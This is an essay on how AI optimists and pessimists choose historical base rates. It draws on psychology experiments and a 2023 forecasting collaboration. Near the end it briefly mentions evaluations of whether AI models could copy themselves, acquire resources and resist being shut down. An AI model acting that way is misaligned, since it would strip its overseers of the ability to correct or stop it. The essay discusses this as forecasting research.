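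Andreessen, who mocked the phrase when others used it about jobs, thinks recent evidence can outweigh eighty years of disappointment. That is sensible, but he should then let pessimists argue that recent evidence outweighs the history of false alarms. Two of his four breakthroughs, agents and self-improvement, are also among the pessimists' main reasons for worry. In 2023 he wrote that people control AI "like any other technology", but a steam engine was not an agent and could not improve itself. He may believe that these features make AI more valuable without making it harder to control, but the history of machines without them cannot show that he is right.

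Andreessen still uses the argument from past fears. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), a conversation published in June, he attributes many common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) compares today's worries about AI to earlier debates about nuclear technology.

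Messer himself relies on history when he writes about jobs. He points out that the car industry came to employ more Americans than the horse economy it replaced, and that printing put scribes out of work but created publishing. He predicts that AI will bring "the most magical stretch of history any human generation has ever lived through", provided that people do not ruin it.

This may be a double standard, depending on how much better he expects life to be. If each generation lives somewhat better than the last, every generation is the most fortunate so far, and a modest version of his forecast continues that trend. If he expects a much larger improvement than any before, past technologies don't support the forecast, and he is treating AI as an exception for benefits but as ordinary for jobs. On jobs, he has direct evidence as well as the history of the car. US unemployment stayed between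 about 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026, so mass unemployment had not arrived by then.

A list of failed prophecies is not enough to show that its compiler uses base rates only when convenient, since the test needs a second statement to compare it with. But one entry in Mueller's list is awkward for optimists who use it. The historian Arnold Toynbee argued after 1945 that wars had been growing steadily more intense and that the Second World War was not the climax. He was extrapolating from past cases, which is an outside view in the looser sense. His failure is therefore a reason for caution about extending historical trends as well as about predicting doom, and it applies equally to an optimist who extends a trend of growing prosperity.

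### Pessimists on failed prophecies and historical cases

Yudkowsky rejected taw's class of failed prophecies, so it would be selective of him to then rely on an equally distant comparison that suited him. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he proposed a class that includes the origin of life, which seems to be such a comparison. But he set it aside a few lines later, writing that the dawn of self-improving AI is not the dawn of life or of human intelligence, any more than it is the invention of agriculture.

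He passes the test in that essay, though a reader may well remember his reference class and forget that he withdrew it. We can also judge any historical example he uses elsewhere by his rule that past cases must be about as alike as homework assignments. The rule allows him to cite a past disaster to explain how a certain kind of mistake happens, but if he cites it to show how likely a catastrophe is, he is doing what he told taw and Hanson not to do.

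In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release it. Stuart Russell likes to tell this story as a warning to people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible.

Scott Alexander admired this story until he noticed that Russell's argument has the same form as one he had been mocking on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. That argument says that because people were wrong to fear coffee, they are wrong to fear AI. Alexander compared it to concluding that AI is a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. While trying to understand why anyone found the coffee argument convincing, he saw that Russell makes a similar inference. Someone wrongly called nuclear chain reactions impossible, so people who call superintelligence impossible may be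 wrong too. Alexander asked how this was any better and found no answer that satisfied him.

He considered two ways the story could work as an argument. The first is as a lesson in humility, since one expert's mistake shows that experts can be wrong. But this only refutes people who claim to be completely certain, and few do. He added that one lottery winner gives nobody else a reason to expect to win. The second is that the story reminds listeners of many similar failures, such as experts who said heavier-than-air flight was impossible. But people have also correctly called many things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. To use the story as a base rate, Russell would have to show that declarations of impossibility are wrong more often than they are right. Similarly, optimists who cite coffee would have to show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore a real danger.

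Alexander doubted that anyone had done either count, and perhaps that anyone could. He thought that requiring such a count every time would rule out over 90% of ordinary argument. By his own account, he had applied a double standard, at least until he noticed it, by accepting Russell's anecdote and rejecting one of the same form that pointed the other way. He asked readers to tell him if they caught him making another argument like the one about coffee.

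None of this shows that Russell was selective. To show that, a critic would need a passage in which Russell rejects an optimist's anecdote because it is only an anecdote. The story is also a reasonable reply to someone who treats an expert's denial as final. It gives no reason to think superintelligence is more likely, and even if it did, that would not settle whether such an AI would be dangerous.

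Mueller and Bregman both judge a forecast by the record of the people who make it, but they reach opposite conclusions about those who warn of doom. Mueller draws on a century of warnings about war, and Bregman on ten years of predictions about AI.

Bregman could defend his narrower class by arguing that someone who has predicted AI well is a better guide to AI than a political scientist who was wrong about nuclear war. That is fair if he applies the same standard to people whose forecasts he dislikes, as he does to the critics who kept predicting that AI would stop improving. He also says that for years he believed those critics and thought researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent. If so, he did not start from the conclusion the track record now supports. But he could have changed his mind for other reasons and chosen the track record afterward.

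Many pessimists give an estimate without citing any past cases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. As reported there, he offers no base rate for this figure. Critics can say the estimate has too little support, but not that he chose base rates to suit it.

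### When a double standard is only apparent

A reference class can be a good guide to one question but not another. Andreessen's history of automation bears on whether AI will cause lasting unemployment, because earlier machines also did work that people had been paid to do. It is weak evidence about extinction, so he can set it aside when discussing that question. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane or a nuclear reactor. Pessimists may use that comparison to argue about how much risk society should tolerate, and still deny that the safety record of aircraft is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

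This defence is so easy to make that it needs a check. One check is to imagine that the class had the opposite rate. Suppose historians discovered that most past technology panics had been justified. An optimist who would then start calling them irrelevant to AI does not really think that relevance depends on similarity. A pessimist who cites the extinct mammals can ask whether he or she would still consider large animals a good guide to humanity's future with AI if most of them had flourished after humans arrived.

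Someone may also quote a base rate only to answer an opponent's. When Yudkowsky replied to taw with a rival class and the word "PONG", he was showing that taw's method could support either conclusion, without committing himself to a view of the true rate. Andreessen could defend his list of panics in a similar way. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that Andreessen was reacting to what he called a "hysterical freakout" over AI in Washington, and in the essay Andreessen concedes that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. This defence no longer applies once the speaker offers the base rate as a reason to think AI is safe or dangerous, because the speaker then has to defend the choice of class.

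The remaining defence for both camps is that a selective motive does not make a conclusion false. In the a16z essay, Andreessen accepts that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. He then questions their motives anyway, calling some of them "Bootleggers", his term for people who profit from restrictions, and he includes those paid to warn about AI. By the same standard, an investor who profits when AI companies grow would be suspect too. Messer similarly complains that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous to feel important, and he runs a business that benefits if readers think it isn't.

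Each side can find a psychological bias that supports its view, just as it can find a reference class that does. As Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten, an optimist can say that people tend to worry too much, and a pessimist can reply that people tend to ignore frightening or expensive problems. Deciding which bias matters more for AI is as hard as choosing between the two reference classes.

Motive affects how much an argument should persuade a listener. Alexander gives an example about the war in Ukraine. Suppose a hundred things matter about equally in a war, and someone points out that Russia has good tanks. The remark is slight evidence that Russia is stronger if the person picked one of the hundred at random, but almost no evidence if they were looking for anything that favoured Russia, because Russia was bound to be ahead on something.

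A base rate can be much weaker evidence when an advocate has searched for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are ten plausible reference classes for AI, and each independently has a 70% chance of giving a reassuring base rate if AI is safe and a 30% chance if AI is dangerous. Someone who picks one class at random and finds a reassuring rate should multiply the odds that AI is safe by 70/30, or about 2.3. An advocate who searches all ten is almost certain to find a reassuring rate if AI is safe, but will also find one 97% of the time if AI is dangerous, because the chance that all ten are alarming is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. A listener who hears only the advocate's favourite class should therefore multiply the odds by about 1.03.

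The same discount applies to a pessimist who searches for an alarming rate. The search doesn't change the facts about AI in either case, so it gives no reason to believe the opposite of what the advocate says. The listener can recover the lost information by asking for the rates in the other nine classes.

### Experiments on the convenient use of probabilities

Quotations can show that a particular person was inconsistent, but not how common such inconsistency is. Psychologists have studied related behaviour in disputes over immigration, guns and the careers of men and women.

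The most relevant experiments are in *It depends* (2019), in which Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues asked people which of several true statistics mattered most to a policy. One was the "hit rate", such as the share of immigrant terrorists who are Muslim, and another was the inverse, the share of Muslim immigrants who are terrorists. Judging how much danger a group poses mainly requires the inverse. The two can be very different when the feared event is rare. In the paper's example, about 75% of NBA basketball players are Black, but only about one Black American man in 43,000 plays in the NBA.

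In the first study, 307 Israeli students read about a plan to expel Eritrean and Sudanese asylum seekers from South Tel Aviv to reduce crime. They saw the hit rate, the inverse and the overall frequencies of crimes and asylum seekers, then chose the figure most important to them and the one they thought an expert policy analyst would pick. In the second study, American participants each judged both a ban on Muslim travel and immigration and a ban on assault weapons, so the researchers could see how the same people treated statistics when the politics changed.

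In both studies, people who supported a restriction rated the hit rate as more important than its opponents did, and opponents favoured the inverse. This was true of the policies that the right preferred and of the weapons ban, which Democrats preferred. *Seeing facts through different eyes* (2019), the University of Colorado Boulder's account of the research, stresses that people did this even when they believed the figures were accurate. Reference class tennis continues in the same way after both sides have checked their facts, because they still disagree about which number to use.

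Van Boven and colleagues considered a more charitable explanation, that supporters and opponents might care about different things, with one side more afraid of terrorism and the other more concerned about refugees. But people who differ only in their values should still agree about which probability measures the danger. Similarly, a pessimist may favour strict rules on AI because even a small chance of extinction seems intolerable. That would explain a disagreement with optimists over policy, but not over whether mammoths are relevant.

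Asking people to take the view of an unbiased expert reduced the gap between the two sides but did not remove it. In the American study, the gap was larger among people who were good with numbers, though the Israeli study did not find this. If the American result is right, the statistical skill of many people in the AI debate may help them defend a convenient reference class rather than notice that it is convenient.

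The invented table of 300 technologies used earlier contains the same pair of statistics. Of its 30 seriously harmful technologies, 20 had caused widespread alarm, a hit rate of 67%. Of the 100 technologies that caused alarm, 20 did serious harm, an inverse rate of 20%. A pessimist could correctly say that people foresaw most of the disasters, and an optimist could correctly say that most alarms were false. Someone who knows that AI has caused alarm and wants to know whether it will do serious harm should use the 20%. That makes the optimist's statistic the better one here, but a 20% chance of serious harm is still a reason for concern.

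Choosing between reference classes is usually harder than this. The researchers had grounds for calling one preference a mistake because probability theory shows why the inverse matters more for judging a group. No similar rule shows whether AI belongs with steam engines or with *Homo sapiens*, and people may disagree about it for honest reasons.

People may also judge a base-rate argument differently depending on who makes it. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked who was more likely to be a doctor. Most doctors in the United States are men, and nurses perform some minor surgery, so by Bayes's rule the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. For example, if the prior odds of being a doctor rather than a nurse are two to one for the man and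 one to two for the woman, and doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, the probability of being a doctor is 95% for the man and 83% for the woman.

In the experiment, 93% of participants said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated the statement of someone who had said the man was more likely, giving it an average of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. In another experiment, 402 people received 30 cents each and could share the money with another person. They gave an average of 4 cents to someone who had made the base-rate judgment that the man was more likely, and 10 cents to someone who had called the two equally likely.

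The disapproval depended on the profession. When Cao and colleagues replaced surgery with carving up a pig, putting out a fire or pouring concrete, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, and participants rated someone who said so close to neutral. Differences in the base rates cannot fully explain this, since butchers and doctors include similar shares of men. The researchers suggest that people may hold stronger norms of equality for high-status professions.

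In a further experiment with 899 people, some learned that a man had performed surgery and others that a woman had. The two groups' estimates differed in the way Bayes's rule requires, so the participants collectively made the judgment that people had condemned in someone else. Each participant learned about only one of the two, however, so the difference appears only between groups. The researchers also note that people could reconcile the two attitudes by attending to different base rates. That resembles the defence that a class suits one question and not another, and it is a reason to ask what someone had in mind before calling them a hypocrite.

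Neither set of experiments was about AI, so they show that people can be selective in this way but not whether AI optimists or pessimists are. A study of AI risk could copy Van Boven and colleagues' design by showing each participant two reference classes, one with a reassuring rate and one with an alarming rate, and asking how relevant each is. Other participants would see the same classes with the rates swapped. Researchers would have to invent the rates and tell participants so. Otherwise, an optimist who read that most past alarms were justified might doubt the figure instead of the comparison. If optimists rated whichever class had the reassuring rate as more relevant, and pessimists whichever had the alarming rate, the similarity of the cases to AI could not explain the difference.

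## Whether outside-view reasoners are a real type

Some people attribute the split over AI to different habits of thought, rather than to either camp picking convenient evidence. On this view, one group looks up how often things have happened and another works out how things happen, which leads honest people to different conclusions about AI. If that is right, a critic could easily mistake a habit for selective use of evidence. Someone who consults base rates about house repairs, elections and illnesses is following the same habit when they consult them about AI, not choosing a method for convenience.

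### What a real type would need

"Outside-view reasoner" is a useful category only if we can define it without mentioning what such people conclude about AI. We could define it as someone who looks for recorded outcomes before considering causes. If we instead defined it as someone who expects AI to turn out like other technologies, it would be circular to then conclude that outside-view reasoners are relaxed about AI.

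The habit also has to be stable across topics, though it can be stronger on some than on others. The invented figures below show the share of each person's forecasts that cite a past frequency, for four people.

| Invented figures | Elections | Epidemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Carla | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Dev | 30% | 60% | 40% |

Ana and Ben both cite base rates less often on AI, where records are scarce, but Ana is 20 to 30 points ahead of Ben on every topic. A reader could therefore guess from their election forecasts which of them would cite more base rates on AI, but the same guess would be wrong for Carla and Dev.

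Finally, the type has to help predict people's beliefs about AI even after accounting for their existing views. If people who cite many base rates also give low estimates of the risk, they might do so only because they expect AI to advance slowly. The habit would therefore have to predict differences in risk estimates among people who agree about the speed of progress. This test is demanding, and perhaps slightly unfair, because a habit of consulting history could be what made someone expect slow progress.

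### One name for many practices

Daniel Kokotajlo once summarised the research on superforecasters and urged people to use the outside view far more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he asked them to stop using the term. Working from a "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people did in the name of the outside view and the inside view.

| Practices people called an outside view | Practices people called an inside view |
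|---|---|
| Taking a frequency from a reference class | Building a detailed model of a mechanism |
| Extrapolating a trend | Extrapolating a trend and arguing that it is the right one |
| Deferring to many people, such as surveyed experts | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| Doubting a claim because it sounds weird | Imagining a scenario in detail |
| Correcting for a suspected bias | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
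| Starting from a prior, even an intuitive one | Having any model at all |
| Averaging several methods by intuition | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive | The same model |

He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. Nobody has counted, but even if the share were half, many supposed outside-view reasoners would have little in common except the name. Their methods can also give different answers. Someone who defers to experts might put the chance of extinction at 3%, the AI experts' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament, while someone who distrusts weird claims might put it close to zero.

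Kokotajlo's main complaint was that the good reputation of reference class forecasting had spread to practices that had not earned it. For example, people who suspect that AI researchers exaggerate AI's importance may lower their own estimates to correct for this and call the result an outside view. But they choose the size of the correction by intuition because they have no data on it.

Cotra's model is on both lists because the label depends on what one compares it with. Kokotajlo thought it could count as an inside view compared with extrapolating GDP, and as an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. We can still use a relative term like "tall" to rank people, but not to sort them into two kinds.

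Yudkowsky's objection applies even to people who use reference classes. He thinks a dispute over the right class for something as new as AI is a dispute between inside views. If he is right, both sides are using the same method with different theories. At his suggestion, Kokotajlo added a note that people sometimes call something a "reference class" when it is only an analogy.

The outside view can lead to radical forecasts as well as calm ones. Robin Hanson, who champions the method, used it to forecast an economy that doubles in weeks, while taw used a reference class that gave a singularity no chance at all. A neutral description of an outside-view reasoner fits both of them, so we could not have used it to predict which one expected radical change. It might be more useful for predicting beliefs about catastrophe, since Hanson also thought it very unlikely that a single AI would suddenly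 overpower the world.

If an outside view needs many closely matching cases, hardly anyone who forecasts an AI catastrophe is taking one, and this debate has almost no outside-view reasoners. That standard would avoid the difficulty with Hanson's argument by excluding it, since it depends on two past jumps in growth. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought that the label "outside view" overstated the strength of Hanson's reasoning.

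### Patterns and mechanisms

The same reviewer kept using both terms anyway. In the reviewer's opinion, the practices on the outside list involve looking for patterns, while those on the inside list involve making specific claims about how things work. This distinction helped the reviewer keep track of what an argument was meant to establish. It did not imply that either kind of reasoning was better, or that a question has only one outside view.

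Another reviewer called the post reasonable but rejected its main proposal. This reviewer had often formed more accurate beliefs by remembering to take an outside view, and thought the useful category was broader than reference class forecasting. The reviewer pointed out that we keep the words "truth" and "entropy" even though people misuse them, and suggested asking people what they mean by "outside view".

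Kokotajlo replied that the moderate proposal was sensible, though he stood by his own. He accepted that something might connect the items on each list, but saw no good evidence that the connection matters to how well people reason.

The contrast between patterns and mechanisms meets the first condition for a type, because it is defined without reference to any conclusion about AI. But it classifies arguments, not people, and most people use both kinds. Scott Alexander used a pattern when he estimated the chance of a great economic change from past growth, and a mechanism when he explained why growth was a better measure than calendar time. Hanson himself described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum.

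This suggests that people rely on patterns to different degrees and that each person's reliance varies by topic. A doctor may use base rates for a diagnosis but reason about mechanisms when her car won't start. Researchers could test this by scoring many people on many topics and separating three sources of variation. Some variation comes from the topic, since everyone cites more frequencies where good records exist. Some comes from the person, as with Ana's steady lead over Ben. The rest comes from particular combinations of person and topic, as with Carla and Dev. If the variation between people is large compared with the variation from these combinations, people have a general habit, even if they don't fall into two separate groups.

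### What forecasters write down

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on these habits because many forecasters explain their reasoning in writing. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament on world politics, economics and security. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters with a checklist that Chang and colleagues described in 2016. The first item was "comparison classes", another name for reference classes.

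Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to identify reasoning strategies in forecasters' written explanations. They built a program to detect comparison classes and found that forecasters' use of them was among the strongest correlates of accuracy.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used a language model to score 55,463 explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning. "Statistical reasoning", which includes taking a base rate from a comparison class, appeared in 19% of explanations. Causal reasoning appeared in 77%, even though the tournament's organisers promoted comparison classes. The two can occur together, and the average explanation contained about 11 of the 60 patterns. If there is a type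 of forecaster who ignores causes, it is probably very small.

The 19% could mean that a fifth of the forecasters always reason statistically, or that all of them do so a fifth of the time. Only the first would suggest a distinct type. The researchers used the older program to score individual forecasters who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season, and the scores for comparison classes had a correlation of 0.28 with accuracy. If forecasters did not differ in this habit, differences in their average scores would be mostly noise and unlikely to correlate with anything. Some of the differences between people therefore seem to be real, but they account for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy (0.28 squared).

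Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, after adjusting for how many questions each person answered. This suggests that accuracy is a stable individual difference. Showing that outside-view reasoning is similarly stable would require a comparable figure for the habit itself, measured across subjects as different as elections and AI.

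An experiment within the tournament showed that people can learn the habit. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, which covered reference classes, averaging and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer explanations, averaging 42.5 words against 29, and still scored higher on statistical reasoning after the researchers allowed for length. The trained group was not significantly more accurate in this sample.

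A learned habit can last, so the experiment doesn't rule out a type. But it suggests that someone who cites base rates may have learned to do so in training, rather than having a different kind of mind. A written explanation may also be a justification that the forecaster composed after making the estimate, as the researchers warn. Someone could reach an estimate by imagining a mechanism and then add a base rate because the checklist recommends one.

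### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 and the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2025. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters and two experts on the subject. They recruited 11 "concerned" experts through the funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Over eight weeks the participants read, forecast and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

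The sceptics and the concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' went from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

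The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer. The best one was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the dispute came partly from differences in worldview that weren't specific to AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that events seldom follow a theory. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, and some said that base rates were a poor guide to something as new as AI. These differences look like good evidence for two types of reasoner.

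The groups' dispute over the burden of proof points the other way. Both applied the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants had in mind the record of species that met a more capable rival, so they thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

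### Different methods or different reference classes

The concerned group started from a reference class. Rosenberg and colleagues report that its members reasoned from the species that died out after humans arrived. One member lowered their forecast during the project after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose. Changing a forecast because of a base rate is taking an outside view in the original sense.

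The sceptics reasoned a lot about mechanisms. They argued that AI would need major advances in robotics, that killing every human is difficult, and that people would react to early signs of danger. Three of them named the number of steps between today and extinction as their main disagreement with the other group. Breaking a catastrophe into causal steps and multiplying their probabilities is an inside view. If five things must go wrong and each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

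A concerned participant noted that their side often made the same calculation in reverse. To take invented numbers, if five things must go right for humanity to survive and each has an 80% chance, humanity has about a 33% chance of survival and a 67% chance of disaster. Forecasters on the two sides differ in which outcome they treat as the default, and that may depend on which past cases seem natural to them.

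The forecasts of economic growth show how two people who both reason from history could seem to differ in method when they differ only in their choice of reference class. The organisers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Sceptics gave probabilities from 0.1% to 11.2%, and concerned participants from 15% to 75%. Someone who uses the last century as the reference class will think such growth very unlikely, while someone who goes back to the Industrial Revolution, as Hanson does, can find historical support for a much higher estimate.

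One difference does seem to concern method. The organisers asked participants how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, a panel of experts chosen by the concerned team agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to give AI the right goals). The median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. But the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and resist being shut down.

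Sceptics therefore seem to want a demonstration before they trust a theory. That is a real difference in what people accept as evidence, but it isn't the usual contrast between outside and inside views, because an AI that resists being shut down in a test is evidence about a mechanism, not a base rate. A simpler explanation for the sceptics' indifference to a theoretical solution is that they doubt AI will develop dangerous goals, so they have little reason to be reassured by an account of how to prevent them.

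Much of the gap was also about timing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. When the organisers asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant answered 2045. Reliance on base rates alone does not easily explain why the two groups agreed so closely about the next thousand years and disagreed so much about this century. If sceptics believe that the world changes slowly, that would explain both. They may draw that belief from history, but it is a belief about the world rather than a method of reasoning.

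Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, offered another explanation in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of different risks were correlated. Karger suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, for instance in whether they expect regulators to respond well. The correlation can't show whether this or a habit of using base rates is the cause, because someone who trusts frequencies will also give a low estimate for every catastrophe that has never happened.

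The project could not have tested whether a type predicts beliefs about AI, because the organisers chose the participants for those beliefs. The groups also differed in profession, social circle and the time they spent. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Most of the sceptics had become superforecasters in tournaments about near-term events, where frequencies are often useful. These differences could all affect how someone argues about AI.

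On this evidence, the groups differed in which reference classes they found natural and in how much they trusted untested theory. The first difference is clear from their arguments. The second is plausible, but nobody has shown that it extends to other subjects. The Institute lists whether it does among its questions for future research.

### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would recruit people without asking what they think of AI, and begin with questions on unrelated topics such as elections, epidemics and building projects. Each question would come with a historical frequency and a causal analysis that implied a different probability. The researchers could then calculate how much weight each person gave to the frequency.

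Suppose the frequency is 10% and the causal analysis implies 40%. A participant who answers 16% has moved 24 of the 30 points from the causal figure towards the frequency, which is a weight of 80%. On half the questions, the researchers would make the frequency the more alarming figure. If the frequency is 40% and the causal analysis implies 10%, the same weight gives 34%. Someone who thinks the world is fragile might answer 34% both times, which would look like a weight of 20% on the first question and 80% on the second. The researchers could therefore distinguish this person from someone who gives frequencies a consistent weight. Repeating the exercise months later on new topics would test whether participants' weights are stable.

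In the AI part of the study, the researchers would first record each participant's existing beliefs about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to control. Then, in separate sessions, each participant would estimate the risk of catastrophe, supposing that historians had found a certain rate of disaster. The rate would be high in some sessions and low in others, and would describe either species that met a more capable rival or new technologies. Participants would know the rates were hypothetical, so nobody could dismiss them as bad history. Three explanations of the dispute predict different results.

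| If people differ in | On unrelated topics | When supposing new rates for AI's reference classes |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The same people stay close to the frequency, whether it is alarming or reassuring | Those people change their estimates most, for both species and technologies |
| The class they find natural | Nobody shows a consistent preference | People respond to one class and largely ignore the other |
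| How fragile they think the world is | The same people give high estimates on most questions | Those people respond more to alarming rates than to reassuring ones |

More than one explanation could be partly true, and the design would let researchers measure each. To test the last condition for a type, they would predict each person's original estimate of AI risk twice, first from the person's other beliefs alone, then from those beliefs plus the weight the person gave to frequencies on the unrelated topics. If the second prediction were no better for people whose data the researchers had held back, the type would not help explain the AI dispute, even if the habit were stable.

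The study would need many more than 22 people. With 22, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 before researchers can easily distinguish it from chance. The correlation between comparison classes and accuracy was 0.28, and researchers would need about 100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting one that size. They would need more to separate several explanations at once.

Such a study would show how people differ, but not whose habits produce better forecasts about AI. Most of the short-term questions in the 2023 project will have answers by 2030, which may give an early indication of that. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group that forecasts 2030 well should be trusted about 2100.
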